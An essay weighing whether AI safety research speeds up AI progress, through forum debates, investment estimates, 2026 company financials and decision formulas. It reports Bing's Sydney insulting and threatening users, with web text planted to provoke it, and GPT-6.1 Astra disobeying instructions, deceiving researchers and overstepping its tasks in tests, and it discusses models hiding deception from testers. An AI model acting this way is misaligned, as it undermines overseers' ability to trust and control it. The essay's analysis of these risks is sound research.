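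Some of the effect on AI progress can be lost at every step. The firm may have switched from a rival product, in which case one AI company gains what another loses. The company may spend the fee on running the assistant or building better legal software rather than on more chips and researchers. Extra chips and researchers usually add less than the ones before them, because a company tries its most promising ideas first. Somebody else might have fixed the citations a few months later anyway. And if the field would have started more slowly without the fix but caught up later, the fix brought powerful AI forward by less than it first seems.

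Nobody has measured the whole chain. The most detailed public attempt to estimate it is an early 2023 argument between Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, in the comments on Christiano's post about RLHF.

### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone did as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, mainly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called this unreasonable and asked how much Habryka thought the world was investing in total.

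Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought it could easily change by half from one year to the next, and that about half of that change depended on which products took off. By these estimates, product success could account for $50 billion to $125 billion. Attributing $10 billion to ChatGPT would give it 8 to 20 per cent of that amount, which he considered a modest share for what UBS analysts had called the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

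Christiano had objected that if ChatGPT got credit for so much, then GPT-3, better chips, Google's decisions and everything else would add up to far more than the total. He later conceded that this was partly a mistake, because independent effects don't add up in that way. If 100 separate factors each push investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical combined swing is:

√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

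Many factors can therefore each be worth $10 billion without exceeding the actual variation. Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he was happy to accept $10 billion as an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Another commenter thought the total was inflated and guessed that the big technology companies would invest about $50 billion between them, which would make the same $10 billion an increase of 20 per cent.

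Christiano guessed that a 2 to 5 per cent rise in total investment would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

Most of the gap arises because Habryka thought that a dollar attracted by ChatGPT sped up progress three to five times as much as an average AI dollar, since more of it would go directly towards general AI and less towards applications. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from other effects, including a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much fiercer. He said he was hugely uncertain about how much less a dollar spent on applications matters, and Christiano had no data on it either.

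Habryka was also worried because he expected regulation to become much harder with Google and Microsoft both committed to AI. A count of weeks doesn't include this effect. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and that sudden breakthroughs can frighten the public into supporting regulation.

### RLHF or a free chat window

All these estimates are for the launch of ChatGPT, a product. To use them against safety research, a critic has to estimate how much of the effect came from RLHF. Habryka put it at half or more, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks of the effect he estimated. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the GPT-3 models that OpenAI had already been selling to developers, which had attracted much less attention.

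Christiano thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good sample conversations. He had seen comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, one trained on examples and one with RLHF, that showed real but modest differences. He thought the free chat page mattered more, because ordinary people could use it without writing code. The underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, and few people had noticed.

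One commenter had found conversations with the earlier example-trained model unimpressive, and felt on ChatGPT's first day that it was much better. But ChatGPT could also keep track of a longer conversation, which may have had nothing to do with RLHF, so this impression doesn't show that RLHF made the difference. Another commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only slightly but prevents many more bad ones. Preventing bad answers would matter a great deal commercially, because a company's decision to release a chatbot depends largely on the worst things it might say.

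In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, internally named Sydney, to its Bing search engine, and it insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took its behavior as evidence that the next best method after RLHF produced a product nobody could sell. He offered to bet that if Microsoft relied on more supervised training alone, the chatbot's failures would stay much worse than ChatGPT's.

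Sydney is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained the model. One commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in a way that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft did the supervised training badly. The two chatbots also differed in more than their training. Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4, and it searched the web, so users could plant text online to provoke it. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns within days and kept the product on the market. That crude fix is consistent with Christiano's claim that companies without RLHF would have found other ways to suppress the obvious problems.

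The episode does support the narrower point that bad behaviour can endanger a launch, so work that prevents it has commercial value. It does not show how much of that value could have come from methods other than RLHF.

### Whether the field would have caught up

Christiano was sure that somebody would eventually have applied RLHF to language models. John Schulman's team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, and Christiano thought Schulman would have done this or something equally good without any earlier safety work. Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety. Habryka knew of only one other lab with its own RLHF system, Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

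One critic said Christiano's work had achieved nothing if others would have done it anyway, and had done harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that in most of science, people's work mainly makes things happen sooner. The benefits and harms then last until someone else would have done the work.

The length of the interval therefore matters as much as the amount of money. Christiano thought the public would have discovered how good language models were by the time GPT-4 came out, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year for only those months, the total increase was about $3 billion.

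He made a similar estimate for himself, a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

Christiano also expected the field to make up most of any time it lost. People often call this the overhang argument, because unused potential builds up and companies then exploit it all at once. He thought that if safety researchers slowed the growth of spending, it would later grow faster from a lower starting point. He preferred that transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so a week gained long before then helps them less.

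The argument works best when public attention is scarce. In 2022 the models were already good but the public hadn't noticed, so whoever showed them off could quickly draw years' worth of interest. It works less well when computing power is scarce, because chip factories and power stations take years to build, and companies that order them late can't recover the lost time just by spending more. How much of a delay is never made up therefore depends on what is scarce at the time, and chips have become much scarcer since Christiano wrote.

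### Under one per cent for the whole field

In the LessWrong thread with Hendrycks, Christiano estimated how much all safety research together speeds up AI progress. He assumed that 10 per cent of AI researchers work on safety and that none of them worries about externalities. He reckoned that adding 10 per cent more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by perhaps 3 per cent, because researchers crowd into the same problems and progress also depends on computing power. Since safety researchers aren't trying to speed up progress, he put their effect at less than 1 per cent.

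One per cent of ten years is about five weeks. Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks for ChatGPT would be 1.5 to 3 per cent of that decade. He credits half of those weeks to RLHF, which would use up most or all of the limit Christiano set for the entire field. One of them must be wrong by a wide margin, unless RLHF was a rare exception.

Some people in the two discussions thought it was no exception. One argued that many of the most valuable ideas come from people who worry about safety, citing RLHF as the main example, and that interpretability research might next inspire better network designs. Another said that most machine learning researchers aren't working towards general AI. If only a quarter of those outside safety are, safety researchers make up about 31 per cent of the people working towards it, instead of 10 per cent, and Christiano's estimate would roughly triple.

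Christiano replied that clever ideas from any source had mattered less than building bigger models. He thought that people who cared about safety had sped up AI mostly by training GPT-3 at OpenAI, which they did deliberately because they expected a big advance. If so, they accelerated AI mainly through capabilities work, and that history is weak evidence about the side effects of making models honest. But his estimate is an average, and a researcher choosing a project needs to know whether that particular project could have effects as large as RLHF's.

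### How revenue pays for research in 2026

In 2023 neither man had a leading AI company's accounts to work from, but Anthropic has since published its own in its share filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the amended filing, which shows that the company took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in that quarter alone, so Habryka's $10 billion would now cover about three months of the company's computing.

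For every dollar of revenue in the quarter, Anthropic therefore spent about 59 cents on compute. Some of that compute runs models for customers and the rest is for research. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* gives an earlier breakdown, in which research and development accounted for $4.1 billion of Anthropic's $6.8 billion compute bill, or 60 per cent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, found that final training runs are a small part of research compute, because frontier companies have to run many experiments to find out which ideas work.

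Revenue did not limit Anthropic's research in 2026, though revenue and research spending have clearly risen together. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. It could pay for far more research without any new customers.

Revenue probably matters more as a signal to investors and suppliers. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it's hard to imagine suppliers agreeing to it if sales had been flat. OpenAI also spends far more than it earns. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to press reports cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If investors add another dollar or two in response to each dollar of new revenue, the effect on research could be larger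 than the revenue itself.

A shortage of chips weakens the link between revenue and faster progress. Anthropic gave $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice as one of two main reasons for its third-quarter loss. Such compute costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. When chips are scarce, some of the extra money only raises their price. Serving a new customer could even slow research for a while if the company has to take chips away from its experiments.

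But leading companies can also outbid other users for compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. Growing revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's total has grown. So some of the money moves existing chips from other work to frontier research, which can speed up general progress even before anyone builds a new chip factory.

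Competition weakens an earlier link in the chain. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Customers kept that money, and most of them don't do AI research. Anthropic also grew partly by overtaking OpenAI, so *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the two companies' revenue to remove that effect. Their combined annualized revenue still rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

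### Redoing the sum

Suppose that research on reliability and honesty permanently raises an AI company's revenue by 5 per cent, and that the company increases its research compute in the same proportion. For Anthropic, the inputs look like this:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $68 billion | Third quarter of 2026, times four |
| Rise in revenue caused by the research | 5%, or $3.4 billion | Guess |
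| Compute per dollar of revenue | 59 cents | Third-quarter accounts |
| Share of compute used for research | 60% | Older breakdown, which may have changed |
| Extra research compute per year | $1.2 billion | Follows from the above |
| Growth in compute spending | Fourfold a year | Epoch AI's estimate of the trend |

Since spending is growing anyway, a permanent rise means that the company reaches each level of spending a little earlier. If x is the proportional rise and g is the factor by which spending grows each year, then:

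days gained = 365 × ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

With x = 0.05 and g = 4, the gain is 13 days. A 2 per cent rise gives 5 days. These figures are close to Christiano's one to two weeks for the same percentages, although he was guessing about a much smaller industry. If spending grew by only 50 per cent a year, the 5 per cent rise would give 44 days and the 2 per cent rise 18. The same percentage rise therefore saves less time when spending is growing quickly, because the company would soon have reached the higher level of spending anyway.

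Thirteen days is close to the highest estimate these inputs allow. The estimate assumes that every leading developer gets the same boost, that none merely takes customers from another, and that the date of powerful AI depends only on spending. But progress also comes from cheaper chips and better algorithms. If these tripled the value of the spending every year, g would be 12 and the gain would fall to 7 days.

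The figure falls further if someone else would have made the same improvement six months later. The research then adds 5 per cent to research spending for half a year, or about 9 days' worth. Under Christiano's ratio, 10 per cent more researchers bring 3 per cent more progress, which would reduce this to under 3 days. Habryka's multiplier of three to five, by contrast, would turn 13 days into 6 to 9 weeks, but he meant it for a product that set off a race, and the current race is already under way.

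An agreement between companies could weaken the link between revenue and research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for companies to disclose how they use their compute. In their hypothetical example, a company normally spends 66 per cent of its compute on capabilities research. Under an agreement to slow down, it spends 20 per cent on that research and 51 per cent on serving customers. An extra dollar of compute would then add less than a third as much to capabilities research. Anthropic's chief executive has called for such coordination, and the company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its own allocation to change. But Anthropic won't slow down alone, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing.

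The sum also leaves out the direct effect of reliability on AI research, which none of the figures above measures. If AI agents do much of a company's research, then agents that make fewer unnoticed mistakes speed up that research without first raising revenue. Anthropic told investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". For reliability work in particular, the direct effect could be larger than the effect through revenue.

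### Models held back by safety tests

Safety work can also change dates by affecting what a company is willing to release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, though, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

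Here stricter safety standards delayed a more capable model, and better alignment methods would have let the company release it sooner. The model's faults included deception. Customers have little reason to pay for removing it, but a company that tests for deception before release can gain a great deal from a method that reduces it. Some honesty research that seemed commercially worthless is therefore valuable to the company, as long as it enforces its tests.

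The size of the effect depends on how often models fail. Suppose three models in ten fail their tests and each failure causes an eight-week delay. If a new method cuts the failures to one in ten, it saves an average of (0.3 − 0.1) × 8 = 1.6 weeks per model. That is about as much time as the 5 per cent rise in revenue gained in the earlier calculation, and the saving could recur with every new model.

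But a model's abilities exist before its release. OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided not to sell it, so its researchers could move on to the next model, and rivals could carry on as before. Holding a model back mostly delays its use and the income from it. It slows research only to the extent that the company needs that income, or would have used the model in its own research but can't trust it.

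OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes the same distinction. The company doesn't release a model that reaches the framework's "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, but not below it, the company also requires safeguards during development. A lack of safety methods could then stop capabilities research, and new methods would restart it.

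It is unclear how firmly companies will keep to such rules. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If a company would lower its standards rather than wait, better safety methods barely change the release date and mostly make the released model safer. Anyone who objects that safety research speeds up releases is assuming that companies would otherwise have waited.

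### Releases that safety research makes possible

Nathan Barnard developed the most worrying version of this objection on LessWrong. He observed that nobody would sell a house-cleaning robot that occasionally killed babies, so research that fixes this flaw also creates a market for the robot. He argued that, for more powerful systems, research could reduce the danger just enough for a company to release something still far too dangerous.

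His reasoning depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a company gains $10 billion by releasing a system and would itself lose $100 billion in a catastrophe. It releases the system whenever it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. If the world gains $50 billion from the release and would lose $10,000 billion in a catastrophe, the release is worth the risk to the world only if that chance is below 0.5 per cent.

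| Research cuts the chance of catastrophe | Company's decision | Expected result for the world |
|---|---|---|
| From 12% to 8% | Changes from holding back to releasing | From 0 to a loss of $750 billion |
| From 8% to 4% | Releases either way | Loss falls from $750 billion to $350 billion |
| From 12% to 0.2% | Changes from holding back to releasing | From 0 to a gain of $30 billion |

The same kind of research does harm in the first row and good in the other two. It does harm when it lowers the risk from above the company's limit to between that limit and the world's. The gap between the limits is wide because the company doesn't bear most of the loss, and it would be wider still if the possible loss included human extinction.

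Barnard added that companies may misjudge the risk as well as ignore the part of it that falls on others. If early safety work prevents accidents with weak systems, a company may grow confident and build a stronger system that fails in a new way. He thought this most likely if dangerous abilities appear suddenly and if nearly solving the safety problem protects nobody. If harm instead shrinks steadily as methods improve, partial progress is useful and the case against the research is weaker.

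He also distinguished research that companies would pay for from research they wouldn't. Stopping a chatbot from making racist remarks mainly benefits the few firms that sell chatbots, so outsiders who do that work may only free the firms' own staff for capabilities research. More theoretical work benefits every developer, and no single firm has much reason to fund it. That makes an outsider's contribution more valuable if it helps, but also more harmful if it supplies the last piece a company needed to release something dangerous. Barnard still favoured continuing safety research, because a research programme is easier to stop than to start, and he wanted people to model the question formally.

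One formal approach models risk as the danger per unit of capability (h) times the amount of capability the company releases (k). If research halves h and k stays the same, the risk halves. But if the company responds by doubling k, the risk returns to its original level, and any larger increase in k makes the risk higher than before. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded similarly to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully.

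Competition can reverse the result. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes teams racing to build powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its skill. When teams differ little in skill, reducing safety can decide who wins, so they take more risks.

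Safety research that reduces how much caution lowers the score changes the score to c − ks, where k now stands for the score lost per unit of caution and falls below 1. Dividing by k gives c/k − s, which produces the same ranking, so the change has the same effect as widening the differences in skill, which makes the race safer in the model. A method that makes models honest without making them worse or slower to build would have this effect.

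Which model fits depends on whether danger is what keeps a company from releasing a system. If the company is withholding the system because it is dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, a partial fix can lead to a release that leaves everyone worse off. If the company would have released the system anyway to keep up with a rival, the fix reduces the danger. A method that only taught a model like GPT-6.1 Astra to hide its deception from testers would do the most harm, because the company would release the model with the original fault.

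## How researchers should weigh the side effect

A speed-up of a few days or weeks counts against a project, but it justifies dropping the project only if M6 is true, the premise that the speed-up does more harm than the research does good. Neither Hendrycks nor Christiano accepts M6 as a general claim about safety work, but Christiano wants researchers to weigh each case, while Hendrycks wants a rule they can follow without doing so.

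### A rule against general capability gains

Hendrycks accepts that the aim is a better balance between safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to improve that balance, and suggested that more cautious researchers avoid any side effects that advance general capabilities. In the exchange with Christiano, Hendrycks recommended avoiding these side effects as the rule to follow in practice.

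He based this on moral philosophy's distinction between a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. A recovering gambler may believe that a bet is wrong only if it leads to ruin, and still do best by refusing every bet, because he judges badly once he allows himself exceptions.

Hendrycks thinks AI researchers are in a similar position because they are uncertain what their work will lead to, have large incentives to make models more capable, and work for competing employers. He also wants a rule that still works when many researchers use it, and they can all check whether a method raises scores on standard tests. He acknowledges that he might be unusually averse to risk and that people won't always meet the standard.

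The rule mainly guards against the direct route. Hendrycks limits it to general capabilities because he considers them measurable and a dominant factor in AI development, so the rule doesn't cover the sales in M2 or the investment in M3.

Hendrycks and Woodside allowed for exceptions to the rule, agreeing that some capability gains might be worth accepting if safety progress ever became impossible without them. But they thought researchers could easily avoid such gains for now in more than a dozen lines of research. If they are wrong, the rule would hold back safety research considerably. A commenter in a related forum discussion guessed that ruling out 30 per cent of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as scaling down all safety work, partly because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

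The rule excludes fairly little research on honesty and robustness. Most work on calibration, concealed deception and jailbreaks can pass. The rule mainly excludes research that makes models truthful by giving them more correct beliefs, and research that helps agents make fewer mistakes on long tasks.

### Ten units of safety for one of capability

Christiano objected to treating the ratio of safety to capabilities as the standard. Suppose one project produces 10 units of safety progress and 1 unit of capability progress, where a unit is whatever takes a similar amount of labour to discover. Another produces 1 unit of safety and no capability. The smaller project has an infinitely better ratio, although it achieves a tenth as much for safety. Christiano preferred the larger one, and proposed scoring projects roughly like this:

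value = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is the number of units of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. The larger project is worth 10 − X and the smaller one is worth 1, so the larger one is better if X is below 9.

| | X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 9 | X = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of safety, 1 of capability | 9 | 5 | 1 | −10 |
| 1 of safety, 0 of capability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

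A ratio would be the right standard if the world could tolerate only a fixed amount of acceleration and researchers had to get the most safety from it. Christiano's units are based instead on the assumption that labour is scarce. Ratios are still useful for comparing projects of similar size. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a forum post, predicts that people who have many ideas and drop them readily will end up working on ideas with better ratios than people committed to one big idea.

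Christiano didn't give a value for X, but the commenter who worried about banning topics suggested three numbers from which we can work one out:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, perhaps 1 to 10 per cent.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities when they ignore side effects, compared with working on capabilities directly. The guess was 10 per cent, which matches Christiano's larger project.
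- C is how many times more harm a month of faster capabilities does than a month of faster safety research does good. The guess was 10.

The harm from ignoring side effects is then A × B × C, or 1 to 10 per cent of the value of the safety work. After further corrections, the commenter estimated it at about 1 per cent.

In Christiano's units, X is A × C. The same labour advances a large field less than a small one, so a unit of capability progress speeds up AI as a whole only A times as much as a unit of safety progress speeds up safety research. These guesses put X between 0.1 and 1, far below 9. Even if safety researchers make up 10 per cent of the field, C would have to reach 90 before the smaller project became the better choice.

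The commenter thought the real disagreement was about B. Some people in the safety community seem to put it at 100 per cent, and at 1,000 per cent for good alignment work. The harm is 10 to 100 per cent of the research's value if B is 100 per cent, and one to ten times its value if B is 1,000 per cent, in which case M6 holds. B will be high for someone who regards RLHF as typical safety work and low for someone who thinks of jailbreak defences.

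C may also have risen. The commenter expected C to grow as the wider world began preparing for AI, because faster progress would then cut short a greater amount of useful work.

### How errors change the sum

Uncertainty about X can favour Hendrycks's rule even for a researcher who thinks X is probably small. Suppose they think there is a 90 per cent chance that X is 1 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 100. The average is 10.9, so the larger project has an expected value of −0.9 and the smaller one is better. The average matters because X could be enormous if acceleration leads to catastrophe, but is negative only if acceleration is good.

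People also misjudge their own projects. If the researcher has overestimated the safety progress by a factor of two and underestimated the capability progress by a factor of three, the larger project really produces 5 units of safety and 3 of capability. Its value is then 5 − 3X, which beats the smaller project only when X is below about 1.3. Such errors are likely even among honest people, because someone who picks the best-looking of 20 projects will tend to pick one whose side effects they have underestimated.

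Hendrycks's rule gives researchers some protection against hopeful guesses about general ability, because it requires them to test that ability with and without the method. The rule doesn't cover effects on sales, so researchers can still misjudge those.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, published by the AI company Conjecture, adds that one group can advance capabilities without anyone else's agreement. If ten groups independently consider the same harmful project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Conjecture also warns that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher excused their own. Christiano's estimate of less than 1 per cent already allows for this, since it assumes that nobody in safety research pays any attention to externalities.

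Conjecture also makes a weaker mathematical argument, that a slight increase in progress early on an exponential curve can bring catastrophe significantly closer. But if capabilities grow by a fixed factor each year, a one-off gain of 5 per cent brings every later level of capability forward by the same number of days, whether the gain comes early or late. The effect grows only if the work raises the growth rate, as a method that sped up AI research might.

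### Rules against stealing, rules against side effects

Christiano thought that avoiding externalities on principle amounted to deontology without most of the arguments that usually support it. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. He wanted rough calculations instead, and said he had seen none from the safety community that supported so much emphasis on externalities.

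He didn't say which arguments he meant, but the usual ones don't fit this case well. A rule against stealing protects a particular owner who hasn't agreed to the loss. People can plan their lives around it, and they can usually tell when someone has broken it. The harm from a capabilities externality is a tiny risk spread over everyone, and experts disagree about whether a given honesty project causes it at all. A rule against causing such externalities can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, if a safety problem goes unsolved as a result.

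People are bad judges of exceptions that benefit them, and this familiar argument does carry over. Conjecture makes it with its own comparison to stealing. Advancing capabilities brings money, prestige and published papers, so people will find plausible arguments for it whether or not it is justified. Conjecture therefore wants the case for any such work to be overwhelming.

That standard is aimed at people who advance capabilities on purpose, for whom the temptation is strongest. Christiano is also more sympathetic to caution about deliberate advances. He thinks safety researchers shouldn't train bigger models just to study their dangers sooner, because the acceleration is larger when it is the goal and most of the safety work that needs a stronger model can wait until one exists. Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise advise safety researchers to let the rest of the field improve capabilities and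 to use the results later. Christiano therefore largely agrees with them about deliberate capability gains, and their dispute is mainly about gains that come as a by-product.

### The cost of talking about AI risk

Hendrycks and Woodside defended leaving commercial effects out of the rule by arguing that objecting to every such effect "proves too much". The same objection would apply to talking about AI risk in public, which may also attract investment.

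This argument counts against anyone who would reject a project for any acceleration. It doesn't apply to someone who uses Christiano's formula, who can subtract a small harm from the value of a public lecture on AI risk and still approve of it. The argument also creates a difficulty for Hendrycks, because if a small commercial effect is tolerable when the benefit is larger, a small gain in general capabilities might be tolerable for the same reason.

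The comparison also assumes that talking about AI risk has had only a small effect on investment, and there is some reason to doubt this. Several founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to build powerful AI partly because they worried that others would build it unsafely. If warnings about AI helped to create two of the leading companies, those warnings may have sped up AI more than any project on honesty. It would then be harder to dismiss all commercial effects as small, since large ones can come from unexpected places.

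### What companies would fund anyway

If customers will pay for a fix, companies have a reason to develop it themselves, so an outside researcher who develops it first only makes it available sooner. Suppose a company would stop its model from inventing citations within six months, while nobody else would fix concealed deception for four years. If each fix does the same amount of good per year, the outsider does eight times as much good by fixing deception.

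The harm from the citation project also lasts only six months, so the argument weakens M5 as well. The argument is a reason for the researcher to choose other work, but it isn't evidence that the profitable work is dangerous. In practice it often leads to the same choice as Hendrycks's worries about acceleration. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to look for neglected problems, and say a problem is more likely to be neglected when it doesn't fit companies' short-term incentives.

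Conjecture doubts that others would have done the work soon. It points out that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little pressure. An obvious improvement could therefore go unused for years. Competition is much fiercer in 2026, so companies probably find profitable fixes sooner than they did then.

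Profit doesn't guarantee that companies will solve a problem. Customers would benefit if the main AI tests stopped rewarding guesses, as Kalai and colleagues propose. Until that happens, a company that trains its model to abstain will rank lower on the leaderboards while its rivals' models keep guessing. Outside researchers can change the tests, which no single company has much reason to do.

Funders have used both kinds of reasoning. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation invited proposals on safe machine learning but excluded those that would improve safety mainly by raising ordinary performance scores. This exclusion resembles Hendrycks's rule but is narrower. One forum commenter noted that it didn't clearly exclude work that makes a model more aware of its own situation, or interpretability tools that turn out to help capabilities more than safety.

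One criterion in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research on the risks of many AI systems interacting, is instead whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. A project to reduce invented citations would struggle to meet that criterion, even if it left general ability unchanged. Two calls on different subjects don't establish a trend, but a funder can answer the newer question more easily than how many days sooner a project would make powerful AI arrive.

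### Objecting to launches instead

Christiano proposed criticizing labs for deliberate hype instead of criticizing useful safety research. He wasn't certain that OpenAI had sought the hype around ChatGPT, but he thought the company clearly hadn't worried much about causing it.

This advice suits a lab's managers better than an outside researcher, who can't control what a company does with a published method. The researcher may still control who sees the method first, for instance by sharing it with national AI safety institutes before publishing. The advice also made more sense in early 2023 than it does in 2026, because more than a billion people already use AI and one more launch reveals less.

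*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, treats capability restraint as a separate requirement alongside safety progress and risk evaluation. It argues that safety progress takes time, and that developers may need to hold back to get enough time. If so, a company or government can gain far more time by delaying a dangerous system than a safety researcher can by avoiding a profitable topic.

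### Assessing each risk separately

Another proposal, from a forum discussion of what counts as safety research, is to stop sorting projects into safety and capabilities. A project can reduce one risk and increase another, so researchers should estimate its effect on each risk. The main example was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge. These methods give AI systems more accurate feedback, so the systems are less likely to learn the wrong goals. They also make the systems more commercially viable, which could hasten misuse, arms races and the arrival of systems that hide their aims.

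The table applies this to three projects. The entries are plausible directions, not measurements.

| Risk | Scalable oversight | Jailbreak resistance | Detecting concealed deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursues goals nobody intended | Lower | Little change | Lower |
| Criminals misuse AI | Higher if strong AI arrives sooner | Lower | Little change |
| Companies race harder | Higher if sales grow | Higher if releases come sooner | Higher if releases come sooner |
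| Governments use AI to censor | Higher if models become easier to steer | Higher | Little change |

The last row comes from a 2026 position paper, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, which argues that methods designed to prevent harmful output can also serve censorship and manipulation. A government that can train a model to refuse to explain how to build a bomb can use the same training to make it refuse to discuss a massacre. No test of general ability would detect this side effect, so a project could meet Hendrycks's standard and still have it.

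This method requires more guesswork, because a researcher who can't estimate X reliably now has to estimate several effects and decide how much each risk matters. It also leaves more room for motivated reasoning, since someone who likes a project can give more weight to the risk it reduces. The method is most useful for finding a serious harm that a single score would miss.

### Which technology arrives first

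The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He called this differential technological development. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022, emphasizing when risk-reducing technologies arrive relative to risk-increasing ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Bostrom for their aim of improving safety differentially.

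Suppose companies will build a dangerous system in 36 months, and researchers will have a reliable way to detect its lies in 40. A project brings the lie detector forward by six months and the dangerous system by two weeks. The detector now arrives after 34 months and the system after 35 and a half. If the two weeks came from a gain in general capabilities, Hendrycks's rule would count against the project, even though the project made the detector arrive before the dangerous system.

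But the same two weeks affect everyone else's plans. An international agreement that would have been ready after 35 months and three weeks would now come too late. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a 2026 forum post, makes this objection to safety work that shortens timelines, arguing that raising money, building ways to verify how companies use their computing power, and advocating for a pause all need time that better AI can't replace. On this view, C is large because so much other work faces a deadline.

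*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* uses a toy game in which each discovery unlocks others to argue that whether a piece of research does more good than harm depends on what the field will build on it. For example, a method for reading a model's beliefs might be harmless today but speed up capabilities later, when someone finds a way to train on what it reveals.

### Improving AI's skills on purpose

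Some safety organizations go further and want to advance selected capabilities. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, from the research group Forethought, says that proposals for international AI projects have overlooked the importance of speeding up helpful AI capabilities. Forethought describes the piece as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers how to improve AI systems' abilities and alignment so that people could eventually hand safety work over to them.

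*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), from a joint project by Redwood and Anthropic, is a more concrete case. The researchers argue that reducing AI risk may depend on how early AI can do the necessary research, relative to when it becomes dangerous. They suggest selectively improving skills such as reasoning about how to govern and align AI. Much of this work has no checkable answer, so they built three tests of how well models handle arguments. In the test that counts most toward the final score, models judge 1,461 arguments against philosophical and other positions, and the researchers compare their ratings with those of human experts.

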